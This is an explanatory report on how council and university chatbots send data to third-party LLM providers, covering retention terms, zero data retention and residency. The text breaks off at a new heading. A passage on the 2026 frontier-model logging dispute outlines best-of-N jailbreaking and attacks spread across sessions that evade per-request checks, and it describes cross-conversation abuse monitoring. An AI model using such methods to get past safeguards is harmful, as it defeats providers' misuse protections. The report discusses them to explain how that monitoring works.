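# Public-sector and educational chatbots that use third-party LLM APIs: data handling, security and cost

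## What a chatbot sends to an outside model with each question

Many governments, schools and universities have website chatbots that answer questions from residents and students about topics such as rubbish collection, benefits, enrolment, fees and exam rules. Older chatbots picked from answers that staff had written in advance. Newer ones use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes an answer to whatever text it receives.

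Many public bodies find it hard to run a large language model in-house. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) cites universities' lack of technical expertise and the high cost of the infrastructure. A common alternative is to rent a model through a third-party LLM API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets an organisation's software send text to another company's model and receive an answer. The model behind a chatbot with a town hall's or university's logo then runs on the servers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft.

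The institution is the public body, school or university that offers the chatbot and is legally responsible for it. The provider is the company whose servers run the model. Text may also pass through intermediaries, which are any companies or software between the chatbot and the provider, such as the firm that built the chatbot. How long a provider keeps a question, which courts can demand it and what the law requires of the institution all depend on what the institution sends, which is usually much more than the person typed.

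### The path of a question

When a student types a question into the chatbot on a university's website, the browser sends it to a server run by the university or by a chatbot company on its behalf. The server checks who has signed in, if the chatbot has a sign-in, and fetches the earlier part of the conversation from its own database.

The server then looks up relevant passages in the institution's own documents or records and adds them to the question, a step called retrieval. This helps because a model trained on general text is unreliable on details such as one university's exam rules. In a common design, software splits the documents into passages in advance and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The server converts the question the same way and picks the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's. If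 an outside company runs the conversion program, the question leaves the university once for conversion, before the main request is sent.

The server then assembles everything into one request. Some institutions pass it through a gateway, software that forwards requests to one or more providers and holds the access keys (long passwords that identify a paying customer to the provider). Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, built its own and tested it for six months with more than 300 users, according to IO+'s *Educational institute must decide for itself which AI it allows* (2025). Before that, staff had paid for AI services themselves and claimed the money back. With the gateway, the Dutch trade outlet Computable reported, Fontys can track exactly who uses which model and at what cost. This helps with budgeting, and it also means the gateway holds a record of each person's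 use.

The provider's servers run the model on the request and return an answer to the institution's server, which stores it and shows it to the student. What the provider keeps afterwards depends on the contract and the settings.

Some chatbots send more than one request to the outside model per question. The model's first output may be an instruction to look something up, such as the date of an exam. The server does the lookup and sends the whole request again with the result attached.

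Hannig and colleagues divide such a system into four layers: the interface, the server software behind it, the API and the model. The university in their study controlled only the first two.

### What one request contains

The models behind these APIs retain nothing of a conversation between requests. If a student asks whether "that" also applies to resits, the model cannot determine what "that" refers to unless the request includes the earlier exchange. Chatbots therefore usually include all the context the model needs in each request.

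| Part of the request | Where it comes from | Personal data it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The institution writes them once and the server attaches them every time | Usually none, unless the server fills in the user's name, course or role |
| Earlier turns | The server's copy of the conversation so far | Everything the person has typed, and whatever the answers repeated |
| Retrieved passages | The institution's documents or records | None in published rules, a great deal in a student file or benefits case |
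| New question | The user, with any file or photo attached | Whatever the user types or attaches |
| Identifiers | The server, if the developers choose to send them | A name, an email address, a student number or a code that stands for one |
| Technical metadata | The server and the network | The time, the access key, the model's name, settings, the sender's internet address |

Instructions vary widely in length. Those at the German university that Hannig and colleagues studied were a single sentence, "You're a helpful assistant." A chatbot that answers questions on behalf of an exams office needs rules on tone, subjects to decline and when to refer someone to a human, which easily run to several hundred words.

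The OpenAI and Anthropic APIs have an optional field for a code that identifies each user, so that the provider can trace misuse to one person without blocking the whole institution. A random code is enough for this, and an email address would give the provider information it doesn't need. The IP address in the metadata is normally that of the university's server, because the student's phone or laptop never contacts the provider.

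A request can identify someone even if it leaves out their name. Personal data means any information relating to a person who can be identified from it, directly or in combination with other facts. If a message mentions that the sender is a third-year veterinary student with glandular fever and an anatomy exam on Thursday, those details may fit only one person on campus.

Some providers also offer to store the conversation for the institution. The server then sends the new question with a reference to the earlier ones. This shortens the requests, but the provider holds the whole exchange, and the model still processes the same amount of text.

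### Deferring an exam in five turns

To get a sense of how much data is sent, suppose a student falls ill and asks her university's chatbot whether she can defer an exam. In her first message, she writes that she has had a fever since Sunday and that the exam is on Thursday. In her second, she asks what proof she needs and mentions that her doctor suspects glandular fever. In her third, she asks whether a doctor's note from abroad will do, since she is staying with her parents. In her fourth, she asks whether a deferral would affect her scholarship, and in her fifth, which form to use and who will read it.

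Providers count text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, and bill by the token. Each of the user's questions is 100 tokens and each answer is 300, so a finished turn comes to 400. The server adds 600 tokens of instructions, 2,000 tokens of retrieved text and all the earlier turns to every request.

| Request | Instructions | Retrieved text | Earlier turns | New question | Total |
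|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 2,000 | 0 | 100 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 600 | 2,000 | 400 | 100 | 3,100 |
| 3 | 600 | 2,000 | 800 | 100 | 3,500 |
| 4 | 600 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 100 | 3,900 |
| 5 | 600 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 100 | 4,300 |
| All five | 3,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 17,500 |

The student types 500 tokens (about 375 words), but the provider receives 17,500 (about 13,000 words), 35 times as much. Each request includes the earlier turns, so the provider receives her first question five times and the message with the suspected diagnosis four times. It also receives the chatbot's answer to that message three times, and an answer about medical evidence is likely to name the illness again.

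The amount of text a chatbot sends is a poor guide to how sensitive that text is. Nearly three-quarters of what the provider receives is instructions and retrieved text, and if the retrieved text comes from the published exam regulations, anyone could read it on the university's website. But if the chatbot can also search student records, the same 2,000 tokens might include the student's name, student number, past deferrals and grades, none of which she typed.

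Each request can leave its own log entry, so there may be five copies of the same message to find and delete, even though the repeats give the provider no new information. The last request contains the entire conversation, so storing or leaking that one request is enough to expose everything the user wrote.

For a conversation of *n* questions, the total is 2,700*n* + 200*n*(*n* − 1) tokens. The first term covers the instructions, retrieved text and new question, which add a fixed amount to each request. The second covers the history, which grows with the square of the conversation's length. Ten questions use 45,000 tokens and twenty use 130,000. From the eighth question onwards, earlier turns take up more of each request than everything else combined. Developers can limit this by dropping or summarising old turns. If the server leaves old retrieved passages in the history, the total for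 five questions rises from 17,500 tokens to 37,500.

### Ways of reaching the model

In the example, the university's own server contacts the provider. A chatbot can reach the same models by other routes, which differ in who receives the text and whose contract covers it.

The shortest route bypasses the institution. A student or an official opens ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini with a personal account and types into the provider's own website. The provider receives the text along with the person's account details and internet address, under the terms the person accepted on signing up. Thys, Vanbrabant and colleagues (2025), writing about AI in education, count the amount of data these tools collect as a privacy concern and give OpenAI's collection of users' input as an example. In December 2026, Illingworth's *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* compared the companies' published terms. OpenAI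 may train its models on content from a personal ChatGPT account unless the user switches this off, but by default it does not train on content from the API or the editions for organisations.

An API connects two programs, and the company that sells access to it usually does so under business terms. Carnegie Mellon University's *Choosing APIs for Secure Data Use*, a guide for its staff and students, uses the term in a way that can mislead. It gives a personal ChatGPT Free account as an example of an "unprotected API", although someone with such an account is using a website.

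With a direct API connection, the institution signs up with the provider and sends requests from its own server under its own key. It decides what goes into each request and can log what it sends. The exam example uses this arrangement.

A cloud company may also host a model that another company trained. Microsoft, for instance, runs OpenAI's models on its cloud service, Azure, so requests go to Microsoft's servers and Microsoft is the provider. Institutions that keep their email and files with a cloud company often find this convenient because they already have a contract with it.

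Institutions can also use finished products. Some are model companies' own editions for organisations. Carnegie Mellon, for example, lists ChatGPT Edu, as well as Gemini, NotebookLM and Microsoft Copilot with a university login. Others come from specialist vendors who build chatbots for councils or schools and choose a model to put behind them. These vendors receive every question first, along with any records the institution has connected, and the institution may have to check the vendor's list of subcontractors to learn which provider receives the data next.

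A reseller buys access from several providers and sells it through one connection. It resembles the Fontys gateway, except that an outside company runs it. Requests often use the reseller's key, so the provider may not know which institution sent them, but the reseller can read them all.

One chatbot can offer models hosted by different organisations. Users of the German university's chatbot could choose between OpenAI's models on Azure and a few open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download) on the machines of a German AI service centre. Their choice determined which organisation received their text. Of the people Hannig and colleagues questioned about both this chatbot and ChatGPT, 78.4% knew they could switch models and 41.4% had done so.

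### What people disclose

How much personal data a chatbot sends to an outside model depends largely on what users type. University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes how researchers collected nearly 250,000 user queries, in several languages, from real conversations with AI systems and marked more than 150,000 phrases that revealed something private. An AI system first judged whether each message revealed anything about its author, such as plans, preferences or details of work, then picked out the exact words and explained what they revealed. Much of this private information came from casual questions that seem harmless.

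The count is of phrases, and one message can contain several, so it does not translate into a share of users. The definition is also broad enough to include a preference or a travel plan, which is far less sensitive than a medical diagnosis. But the exam-deferral conversation would meet a much stricter definition from its first line. People who ask a public body for help often have to describe an illness, a debt or a family situation to get a useful answer, so a benefits or student-services chatbot probably receives more sensitive material per question than a general assistant does.

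Shaojie Tang, a co-author of the Buffalo study, adds that because people use these tools through accounts, "every prompt is connected to a real person." This is true of consumer accounts, but a university's server can remove the connection by sending prompts without an identifier. It cannot stop students from typing their own names.

Staff disclose other people's data as well as their own. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) describes two incidents behind a warning from the Dutch data protection authority. A family doctor's assistant had entered patients' details into a program that used ChatGPT, and an employee of a telecoms company had done the same with a database that included customers' addresses.

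The municipality of Eindhoven had a much larger case in autumn 2025, which Illingworth retells from two Dutch broadcasters. According to Omroep Brabant, the regional broadcaster, council staff had put files about residents and colleagues into ChatGPT and similar public websites. The files included CVs, internal reports and papers drawn up under the Dutch Youth Act, and most came from the care and support departments. The council discovered this when it sampled its outgoing data traffic. On 23 October it notified the privacy regulator and barred employees from using public AI websites. Techzine, a Dutch technology news site, reported that the council had blocked the sites.

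The council said it could not establish how much had been sent. In June 2026 the national broadcaster NOS reported that more than 1,000 documents had been sent in a single month. It also reported that the council had asked OpenAI to delete the files and that OpenAI had not confirmed doing so.

None of this involved a council chatbot. The heading on Gemeente Eindhoven's news page refers to a data leak through "openbare AI" (public AI). Staff were using the first route described above, in which requests don't pass through the institution's server, so the council had to examine its network traffic to find out. If the same employees had used a chatbot on the council's server, the documents could still have reached an outside provider, but the council could have had a log of what was sent and a contract that let it demand deletion. The case is good evidence that busy staff readily paste whole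 files into a chat window, but it is poor evidence of how council chatbots fail.

Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, a note for employers on the law firm Ploum's website, attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience, not malice. A survey from the same month as Eindhoven's notification suggests that these conditions were common. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) reports that 55% of Dutch municipal employees used AI tools at work, while 63% of the municipalities' IT decision-makers said they did not know how such tools handle the data of citizens and organisations. The research firm Motivaction surveyed the IT decision-makers, so the 55% is probably their impression of staff use. Uniserver, the infrastructure company that paid for the survey, used it to recommend private AI on Dutch infrastructure.

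### Whom users trust

If people feel safer with their university's chatbot than with ChatGPT, they may tell it more. The German study is useful here because the two systems were so similar underneath. Hannig and colleagues surveyed 526 students and employees between March and May 2025, a few months after the university launched its chatbot. The main comparison is based on the 116 who regularly used both that chatbot and ChatGPT and answered the same questions about each.

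These 116 people trusted the university's chatbot more, had fewer privacy concerns about it and noticed fewer invented facts in its answers. All three differences held up after a correction for testing several hypotheses. Yet the university had not trained its own model. Its chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, hosted on Microsoft's Azure in a Swedish data centre, and GPT-4o also powered ChatGPT at the time. The pattern was the same among the 68 people who had never switched from the default.

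Some of the extra confidence in privacy was justified. The university had excluded chats from model training and kept the processing within the EU, whereas 87.1% of these users had the free version of ChatGPT. A further safeguard restricted the chatbot to the university's internal network, which limits who can open it but does not affect what the server sends to Azure.

Hannig and colleagues suspect that the university's logo and colours partly explain the gap between the two systems, because they suggest a careful and benevolent host that would not share data with third parties. Their survey could not test this, since no group saw the same chatbot without the logo. It also recruited partly through the chatbot's start page, which may have brought in people who already liked it. People with more trust in the university did not show a larger gap between the two systems, which does not fit well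 with the idea that trust in the university carried over to its chatbot.

The survey measured attitudes and did not examine the content of chats, so it offers no direct evidence that trusting users type more sensitive things. The paper does cite a leak at Samsung, where employees disclosed sensitive information through ChatGPT, as an example of what false expectations of privacy can lead to.

A short quiz at the end tested participants' knowledge of the university's chatbot, including whether the university had trained its models. Of the 116 participants, 21.6% got all five answers right and 14.7% got none right. The differences between the two systems remained when Hannig and colleagues took these scores into account, which suggests that an information page about where the model runs may not be enough to correct users' expectations.

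## What the model provider keeps and who can read it

Once a request reaches the provider's servers, the institution can no longer see what happens to it and has to rely on the provider's terms. Those terms determine whether the provider trains its models on the text, whether it stores the text, and whether its staff can read it. People often confuse these. For example, a provider can promise never to train on a student's question but still store it for a month, with or without letting employees read it.

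### Training

Providers make similar promises to paying API customers about training. OpenAI has not trained on API text by default since March 2023. Anthropic promises in its developer page *API and data retention* not to train on retained data without express permission. Microsoft makes a similar promise for the models it hosts in Foundry, its cloud service for AI models, and says that OpenAI cannot see the prompts. This would include prompts from the German university's chatbot.

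Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, allow Google to use text from its free service to improve its products and models. Human reviewers may read and annotate that text after Google has disconnected it from the customer's account and access key, and Google tells customers not to submit personal information. Google does not use prompts or answers from its paid service to improve its products.

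Google counts API use as paid only if it runs through a project with an active billing account. A developer who tests a school chatbot on the free quota with real student questions may therefore be giving Google training material. For institutions in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK, Google applies its paid data rules even to free use. It also requires customers to use the paid service for any chatbot they offer to people in those places. The same terms exclude services that under-18s are likely to use, which is a separate problem for schools.

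Paying customers can still give up this protection in exchange for a discount. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a Contributor Tier that takes up to 50% off the price of certain models, including Gemini 4 Argon. In return, Google handles the text under the rules for unpaid use. A council short of money could cut its bill this way, but it would be giving Google its residents' questions as training material.

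### Processing and caching

The provider's machines load each request into memory, run the model and check the text with automatic filters. Microsoft's filters check both the prompt and the answer for harmful content. None of the text becomes part of the model, and the provider could delete everything once the answer has gone back to the institution's server.

Providers usually store some of a model's intermediate results to process later requests faster, which is called prompt caching. The model computes a large set of numbers for each token it reads. All five requests in the exam-deferral conversation begin with the same 600 tokens of instructions, so the provider can keep the numbers for that opening and reuse them.

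OpenAI may hold these numbers, encrypted, on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours. Anthropic holds them only in memory and deletes them promptly when the cache expires. Google's Gemini API also caches them in memory, for up to 24 hours, and Google considers this compatible with a promise to store nothing.

Institutions can also reach Google's models through Google Cloud, which has its own terms. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, some models write cached data to durable storage when memory runs out. Google encrypts this data and deletes it within 24 hours, but customers cannot use their own encryption keys for it. Durable caching is on by default, so an institution whose rules forbid any storage on disk has to switch it off.

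The cached numbers are not readable text and they disappear within a day. For most institutions the logs matter far more.

### Logs for catching misuse

Providers check prompts and answers for banned uses such as fraud or malware, a process called abuse monitoring. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of all API use for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of automatic classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "harmful". For the exam conversation, the logs could hold all five requests and their answers, 19,000 tokens in total. If the university also uses OpenAI's program to convert questions for retrieval, OpenAI logs each question again. OpenAI can keep logs longer if it needs them to protect its services or if the law requires it, as a US court order did in 2025.

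Anthropic's documents seem inconsistent about whether it stores data from ordinary API use. On its developer page, as of 25 November 2026, Anthropic states that by default it does not retain prompts and answers, except for its most capable models. In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, its retention policy for commercial customers as of June 2026, it promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, which implies that it may store them until then.

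The 30-day figure is the safer one to plan on. The developer page refers customers to the commercial policy for standard terms, and the setting that turns storage on for part of an account is labeled "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". When Anthropic introduced a 30-day rule for its strongest models in June, it told customers without a special agreement that nothing would change, which implies that it was already storing their text.

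If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company may keep the inputs and outputs much longer, for up to two years, and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It keeps feedback that customers send, such as a thumbs-up or a bug report, for five years.

For paid use, Google keeps prompts, any added context and the answers for 55 days for its own checks, according to its *Additional usage policies*. Its terms for paid use give only a "limited period of time". Google also keeps a second set of logs for the customer's own use. These are on by default in projects created since 26 October 2026, and Google keeps them for up to 55 days unless the project owner chooses a shorter period or turns them off. A new chatbot can therefore leave two copies of each conversation at Google, and its developers may not know about the second.

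On Google Cloud, Google logs prompts sent to its own Gemini models only after classifiers detect something suspicious, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default, but institutions on the standard online terms are not.

Microsoft logs more selectively. When its algorithms detect signs of repeated misuse, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models do the first check without storing the text. Microsoft stores text only for human review, and its data-handling page doesn't give the number of days it keeps that text.

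### When employees read a conversation

A log that only software examines is less intrusive than one that strangers read. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft say that people mainly look at text that software has flagged.

Microsoft gives the most detail on who can read stored text. Its authorised reviewers can open only text that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern of use. They look up requests by number, work on specially secured computers and need a team manager's temporary approval each time. For models deployed in the EEA, the reviewers work in the EEA.

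Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it keeps from its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a small group of approved reviewers who can open text through a controlled route, for example after a flag. It also describes a log of every access, which the reviewers cannot alter. Google lets authorised employees assess flagged prompts and answers and correct the classifier's result.

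OpenAI's data page has no comparable description of its reviewers. It describes certain arrangements as excluding data from human review, which implies that staff may read ordinary logs.

The rules for consumer accounts are different. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* relayed an investigation by the news site 404 Media into this practice. That is a reason to keep official business out of personal accounts, but it is weak evidence about what happens to API traffic.

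Provider staff will read few of the conversations that reach a public chatbot, but those they do read may be among the most sensitive. A student reporting harassment may paste in the messages she received, and a resident in distress may describe violence at home. Google's filters look for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit text and dangerous content, and a classifier can wrongly flag a victim's account of abuse as abusive. At Anthropic, such a mistake could keep the student's message on file for up to two years, whereas an ordinary question would be deleted within a month.

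### Features that store text until someone deletes it

Abuse logs expire on their own. Application state, the content that a provider stores because a feature needs it, often does not.

OpenAI's storage rules vary by endpoint, the web address for each API function. Chat Completions, an older way to send a prompt and get an answer, generally stores no application state. Responses, a newer one, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer sets the "store" parameter to false. The Conversations endpoint keeps the entire dialogue until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps uploaded files until they are deleted or reach an expiry date set by the developer, and it keeps the contents of vector stores, the search indexes it hosts for customers.

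OpenAI removes vector stores and saved threads 30 days after the customer deletes them, and keeps them indefinitely if nobody does. A chatbot project that ends without deleting its data could leave years of uploaded documents on OpenAI's servers.

Other providers also have features that store data. Anthropic stores data for 29 days when a customer uses batch processing, which lets the customer submit many requests at once and collect the answers later. It keeps files until they are deleted or reach a set expiry. Google's Interactions API saves the state of a conversation by default. Microsoft stores conversation histories and files in the customer's own Azure account, where the customer can delete them at any time. This gives the institution more control but also makes it responsible for deleting the data.

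### The four providers compared

The table shows the standard terms, before any special agreement. These rules change often, so the last column gives the date for each.

| Provider and route | Trains on the text | Stores by default | Staff can read | Ways to reduce storage | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Abuse logs for up to 30 days, some features until deletion | Possibly, for logged text | ZDR or modified abuse monitoring, on approval | As of 23 November 2026 |
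| Anthropic API | Only with permission | Up to 30 days, flagged text up to 2 years | Yes, mainly after a flag | ZDR on approval, usually not for the strongest models | As of 25 November 2026, 30-day policy as of June 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry, models sold by Azure | Only with permission | A sample of suspicious text | Yes, after a flag or a suspicious pattern | Modified abuse monitoring, on approval | Last changed 3 October 2025 |
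| Google Gemini API, unpaid | Yes, except in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Abuse logs for 55 days, no stated limit for text used in training | Yes, including to improve products | Switch to paid use | Effective 23 March 2026 |
| Google Gemini API, paid | No | Abuse logs for 55 days, plus the customer's own logs | Yes, after a flag | ZDR for each project, on approval | Effective 23 March 2026, 55-day rule as of May 2026 |
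| Google Cloud, Gemini models | Only with permission | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days | Yes, after a flag | Master Agreement, caching switched off | As of 23 November 2026 |

A customer who uses a model through a cloud platform may be subject to the model developer's terms instead of the platform's. When a customer uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the data and its retention rules apply. When the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the processor. An institution that buys two models from one cloud may therefore have to read two sets of terms.

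### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store prompts or answers after it has replied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all require approval for ZDR. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation account, so if a university opens a second account, ZDR does not cover that account until Anthropic enables it there too. Google approves it for individual projects.

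OpenAI offers two data retention controls, zero data retention (ZDR) and modified abuse monitoring. ZDR keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs and forces the "store" parameter to false. Modified abuse monitoring also keeps the text out of the logs, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from storing application state. If a chatbot used the Responses endpoint with its default settings, OpenAI would still keep a copy of each response for at least 30 days. Under either control, the customer takes responsibility for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies.

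Microsoft's nearest equivalent is also modified abuse monitoring. Only managed customers, roughly those with their own Microsoft account team, may apply, which could exclude a small town. For approved customers, Microsoft stops storing text for human review, but automatic checks may continue. If those checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on or risk losing access.

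The word "zero" has exceptions:

- **Flagged text.** Anthropic may keep it for up to two years even under ZDR. It also keeps the results of its classifiers, as Anthropic explains in a separate note on these agreements.
- **Illegal images.** OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review under every arrangement.
- **Search and outside tools.** The Gemini API stores prompts and answers for 30 days whenever a chatbot uses Google Search to support its answers, and Google offers no way to turn this off. A website or outside tool that the model contacts may keep what it receives under its own rules.
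- **The provider's own website.** Anthropic's agreement does not cover its Console, where developers try out prompts. A member of staff who pastes in a real conversation to find out why the chatbot gave a bad answer has stepped outside the arrangement.

A customer can check some of the provider's retention settings itself. In Azure's management portal, the technical view of a Foundry resource shows an entry named "ContentLogging" with the value "false" if Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. If storage is on, the entry doesn't appear, so an administrator has to check that it is there. OpenAI shows approved customers a data retention tab, where an administrator can disable the retention controls for a single project. An institution should therefore check every project it has created since it got approval.

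### The exam conversation under zero data retention

Suppose the university in the exam-deferral example has zero data retention (ZDR) from OpenAI. In the design used so far, the university's server keeps the conversation history and sends it with each request through an eligible endpoint. OpenAI therefore stores none of the conversation, except possibly an encrypted cache for up to a day.

Now suppose a developer simplifies the code by letting OpenAI store the history through the Conversations endpoint. The student also attaches a photo of her foreign doctor's note to her third message, and the server uploads it as a file so that later requests can refer to it. Neither the Conversations endpoint nor file upload is eligible for zero data retention (ZDR).

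| Design of the chatbot | What the provider holds after the fifth answer |
|---|---|
| No ZDR, university sends the history each time | Up to 19,000 tokens in abuse logs, for up to 30 days |
| ZDR, university sends the history each time | No conversation text, possibly an encrypted cache for up to 24 hours |
| ZDR, provider stores the conversation | All five questions and answers, until the university deletes them |
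| ZDR, doctor's note uploaded as a file | The note, until deletion or a set expiry date |
| ZDR, student records in a search index hosted by the provider | The records, until 30 days after the university deletes them |

The last three designs leave sensitive material at the provider for longer than the first, even though the first has no special agreement. The university might tell students in good faith that the provider keeps nothing, while the provider holds a doctor's note with a student's name and diagnosis. Hosting an index of published exam regulations with the provider would do no harm.

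Developers may get no warning when they use a feature that their zero data retention (ZDR) agreement doesn't cover. Anthropic's API lets the request through, because Anthropic treats the use of such a feature as the customer's choice to leave the agreement for that data. For customers with an arrangement for US health data, the API generally rejects requests that use a feature outside the agreement. The problem can also arise long after launch, for example if a university uses batch processing to sort last term's conversations by topic. Anthropic would then store those conversations for 29 days, and OpenAI would store them until they are deleted.

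Most of the remedies are simple. The server can keep the conversation history itself, send photos inside the request, and run searches on the university's own machines. Zero data retention (ZDR) covers only the provider's copies, so the university still has to decide how long its own database keeps conversations.

### The 2026 dispute over the strongest models

Until mid-2026, large customers could generally expect zero data retention (ZDR) from the model companies. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for approved partners, a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. It required 30 days of data storage for both on every platform, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines the models subject to this rule as those whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier models and create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic has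 since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models to the list.

Its reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests, so a system that discards each request after checking it would miss them. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Each attempt looks like a minor oddity on its own. Anthropic made the same argument about state espionage and data extortion, where an attacker can spread the work across sessions and accounts.

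Many customers, particularly in regulated industries, could not accept the rule. Anthropic later listed their difficulties in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Some work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, while others would have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts if a new company held their data. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, a report for the trade site CX Today, Willing (2026) names banks, healthcare providers and law firms among those who could not adopt the models, and adds that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use.

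The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows an organisation to have another company store personal data under a suitable contract, so Willing's claim that this kind of storage violates the GDPR is too broad. The objection is stronger where professional secrecy or an earlier promise to customers rules out the extra copy.

In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its data-logging rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called the rule essential. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the report.

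OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it announced Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It agreed that some risks appear only over time. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one.

In OpenAI's design, prompts and answers stay on storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer has. Automatic systems look for patterns across related conversations. If they find one, OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of the alert but not the text behind it. The customer can then investigate in its own records and choose whether to share them. OpenAI's software still has to read the text, so the promise covers only storage and human access.

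On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including some in the public sector. Customers can separately choose to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, use their own encryption keys, and have the review done fully automatically. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage and data traffic.

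The alerts go to the customer's own staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must find people to handle them. A bank has a security team for this, but a town council may have one IT officer, who would have to protect a new log of residents' questions and assess the alerts.

Anthropic had not dropped its storage rule for most customers, although Willing's headline suggests it had. On 24 November, it still listed 30 days as the default minimum for Covered Models. It was offering eligible customers temporary ZDR on the Fable models for their "own internal business applications". A chatbot for residents or students might not count as internal, so an institution would have to ask. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November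 that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the system as a public beta, an early version open to customers.

Anthropic states that data from Covered Models on Google's platform stays in Google's cloud, but Google Cloud tells customers that to use Fable 5 they must enable data sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. An institution should get a written answer about which applies before it sends personal data to these models through Google's cloud.

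OpenAI, too, can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR). It launched its next frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, with ZDR for approved customers on supported endpoints, but its terms of 23 November let it end ZDR for particular models and customers after written notice. It would then use one of two fallbacks. Under the first, it keeps encrypted logs that staff do not read unless the law requires it. Under the second, which it reserves for cases of severe risk, it may store text that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

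Neither company's announcement reports how many attacks the company found in stored conversations after checks on single requests had missed them. The argument for storing conversations is plausible, especially for models that can run cyberattacks, but outsiders cannot yet weigh the benefit against the loss of privacy.

Most public chatbots can avoid the dispute by using a less powerful model. Anthropic's rule covers only the models on its list. Willing describes Fable 5.1 as a model for long autonomous work, including coding projects that last several days. A chatbot that answers questions about exam deferrals doesn't need that capability, and an institution that runs it on another Claude model can still apply for ordinary ZDR without setting up its own monitoring store.

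## Where the data is held and which courts and governments can reach it

If a provider keeps logs for 30 days, they are stored in some country, and a court or government may be able to demand them during that time. Institutions often try to reduce this risk by asking for data residency, a commitment to store their data in a chosen region. That commitment may not cover where the model runs, and American courts can often obtain data stored in Europe through the company that holds it.

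### Storage and processing

Storing text leaves a copy on disk, while processing only passes it through a machine's memory as the model runs. A provider can store text in one country and process it in another. OpenAI offers API customers a choice of ten regions, but for seven of them it promises only that data will be stored there, not processed there.

| Region | OpenAI stores text there | OpenAI runs the model there |
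|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes |
| Europe (EEA and Switzerland) | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes, for a few models |
| United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea | Yes | No |

For customers in the last row, OpenAI may process text outside the region and store it there temporarily.

OpenAI's promise to store data in a chosen region can cover very little. Outside the United States, OpenAI offers data residency only to customers it has approved for zero data retention (ZDR) or a similar control. If a British university has ZDR and keeps the conversation history on its own server, OpenAI has almost nothing to store in the UK, yet it may run the model in another country when a student asks about glandular fever. UK residency matters more to a university that uses storage features such as saved files.

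Data residency also depends on the developer, who chooses a region when creating a project and has to write code that sends each request to that region's own web address. OpenAI routes requests to the US and EU addresses through another company, the network provider Cloudflare, which decrypts them inside the region.

OpenAI's commitment covers customer content (prompts, answers and files). It does not cover outside tools that the chatbot calls or what OpenAI calls system data, which includes account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. It also excludes the templates that developers write to get answers in a fixed format. A template with a field called "diagnosis" reveals what a chatbot collects, though not what any student wrote.

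At Microsoft, the deployment type that the developer chooses determines where prompts are processed. A standard deployment processes them in the geography that the customer picked. A DataZone deployment may process them anywhere in a larger zone, such as any EU member state if the customer's resource is in the EU. A Global deployment may process them anywhere Microsoft runs the model. Stored data stays in the chosen geography under all three. Batch processing is always Global, so a Dutch council that sorts old conversations in overnight batches could have them processed outside the EU even if its live chatbot runs entirely within it.

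A buyer who asks a vendor "Is our data in Europe?" can therefore get an honest yes about storage and learn nothing about processing.

### The order to keep deleted logs

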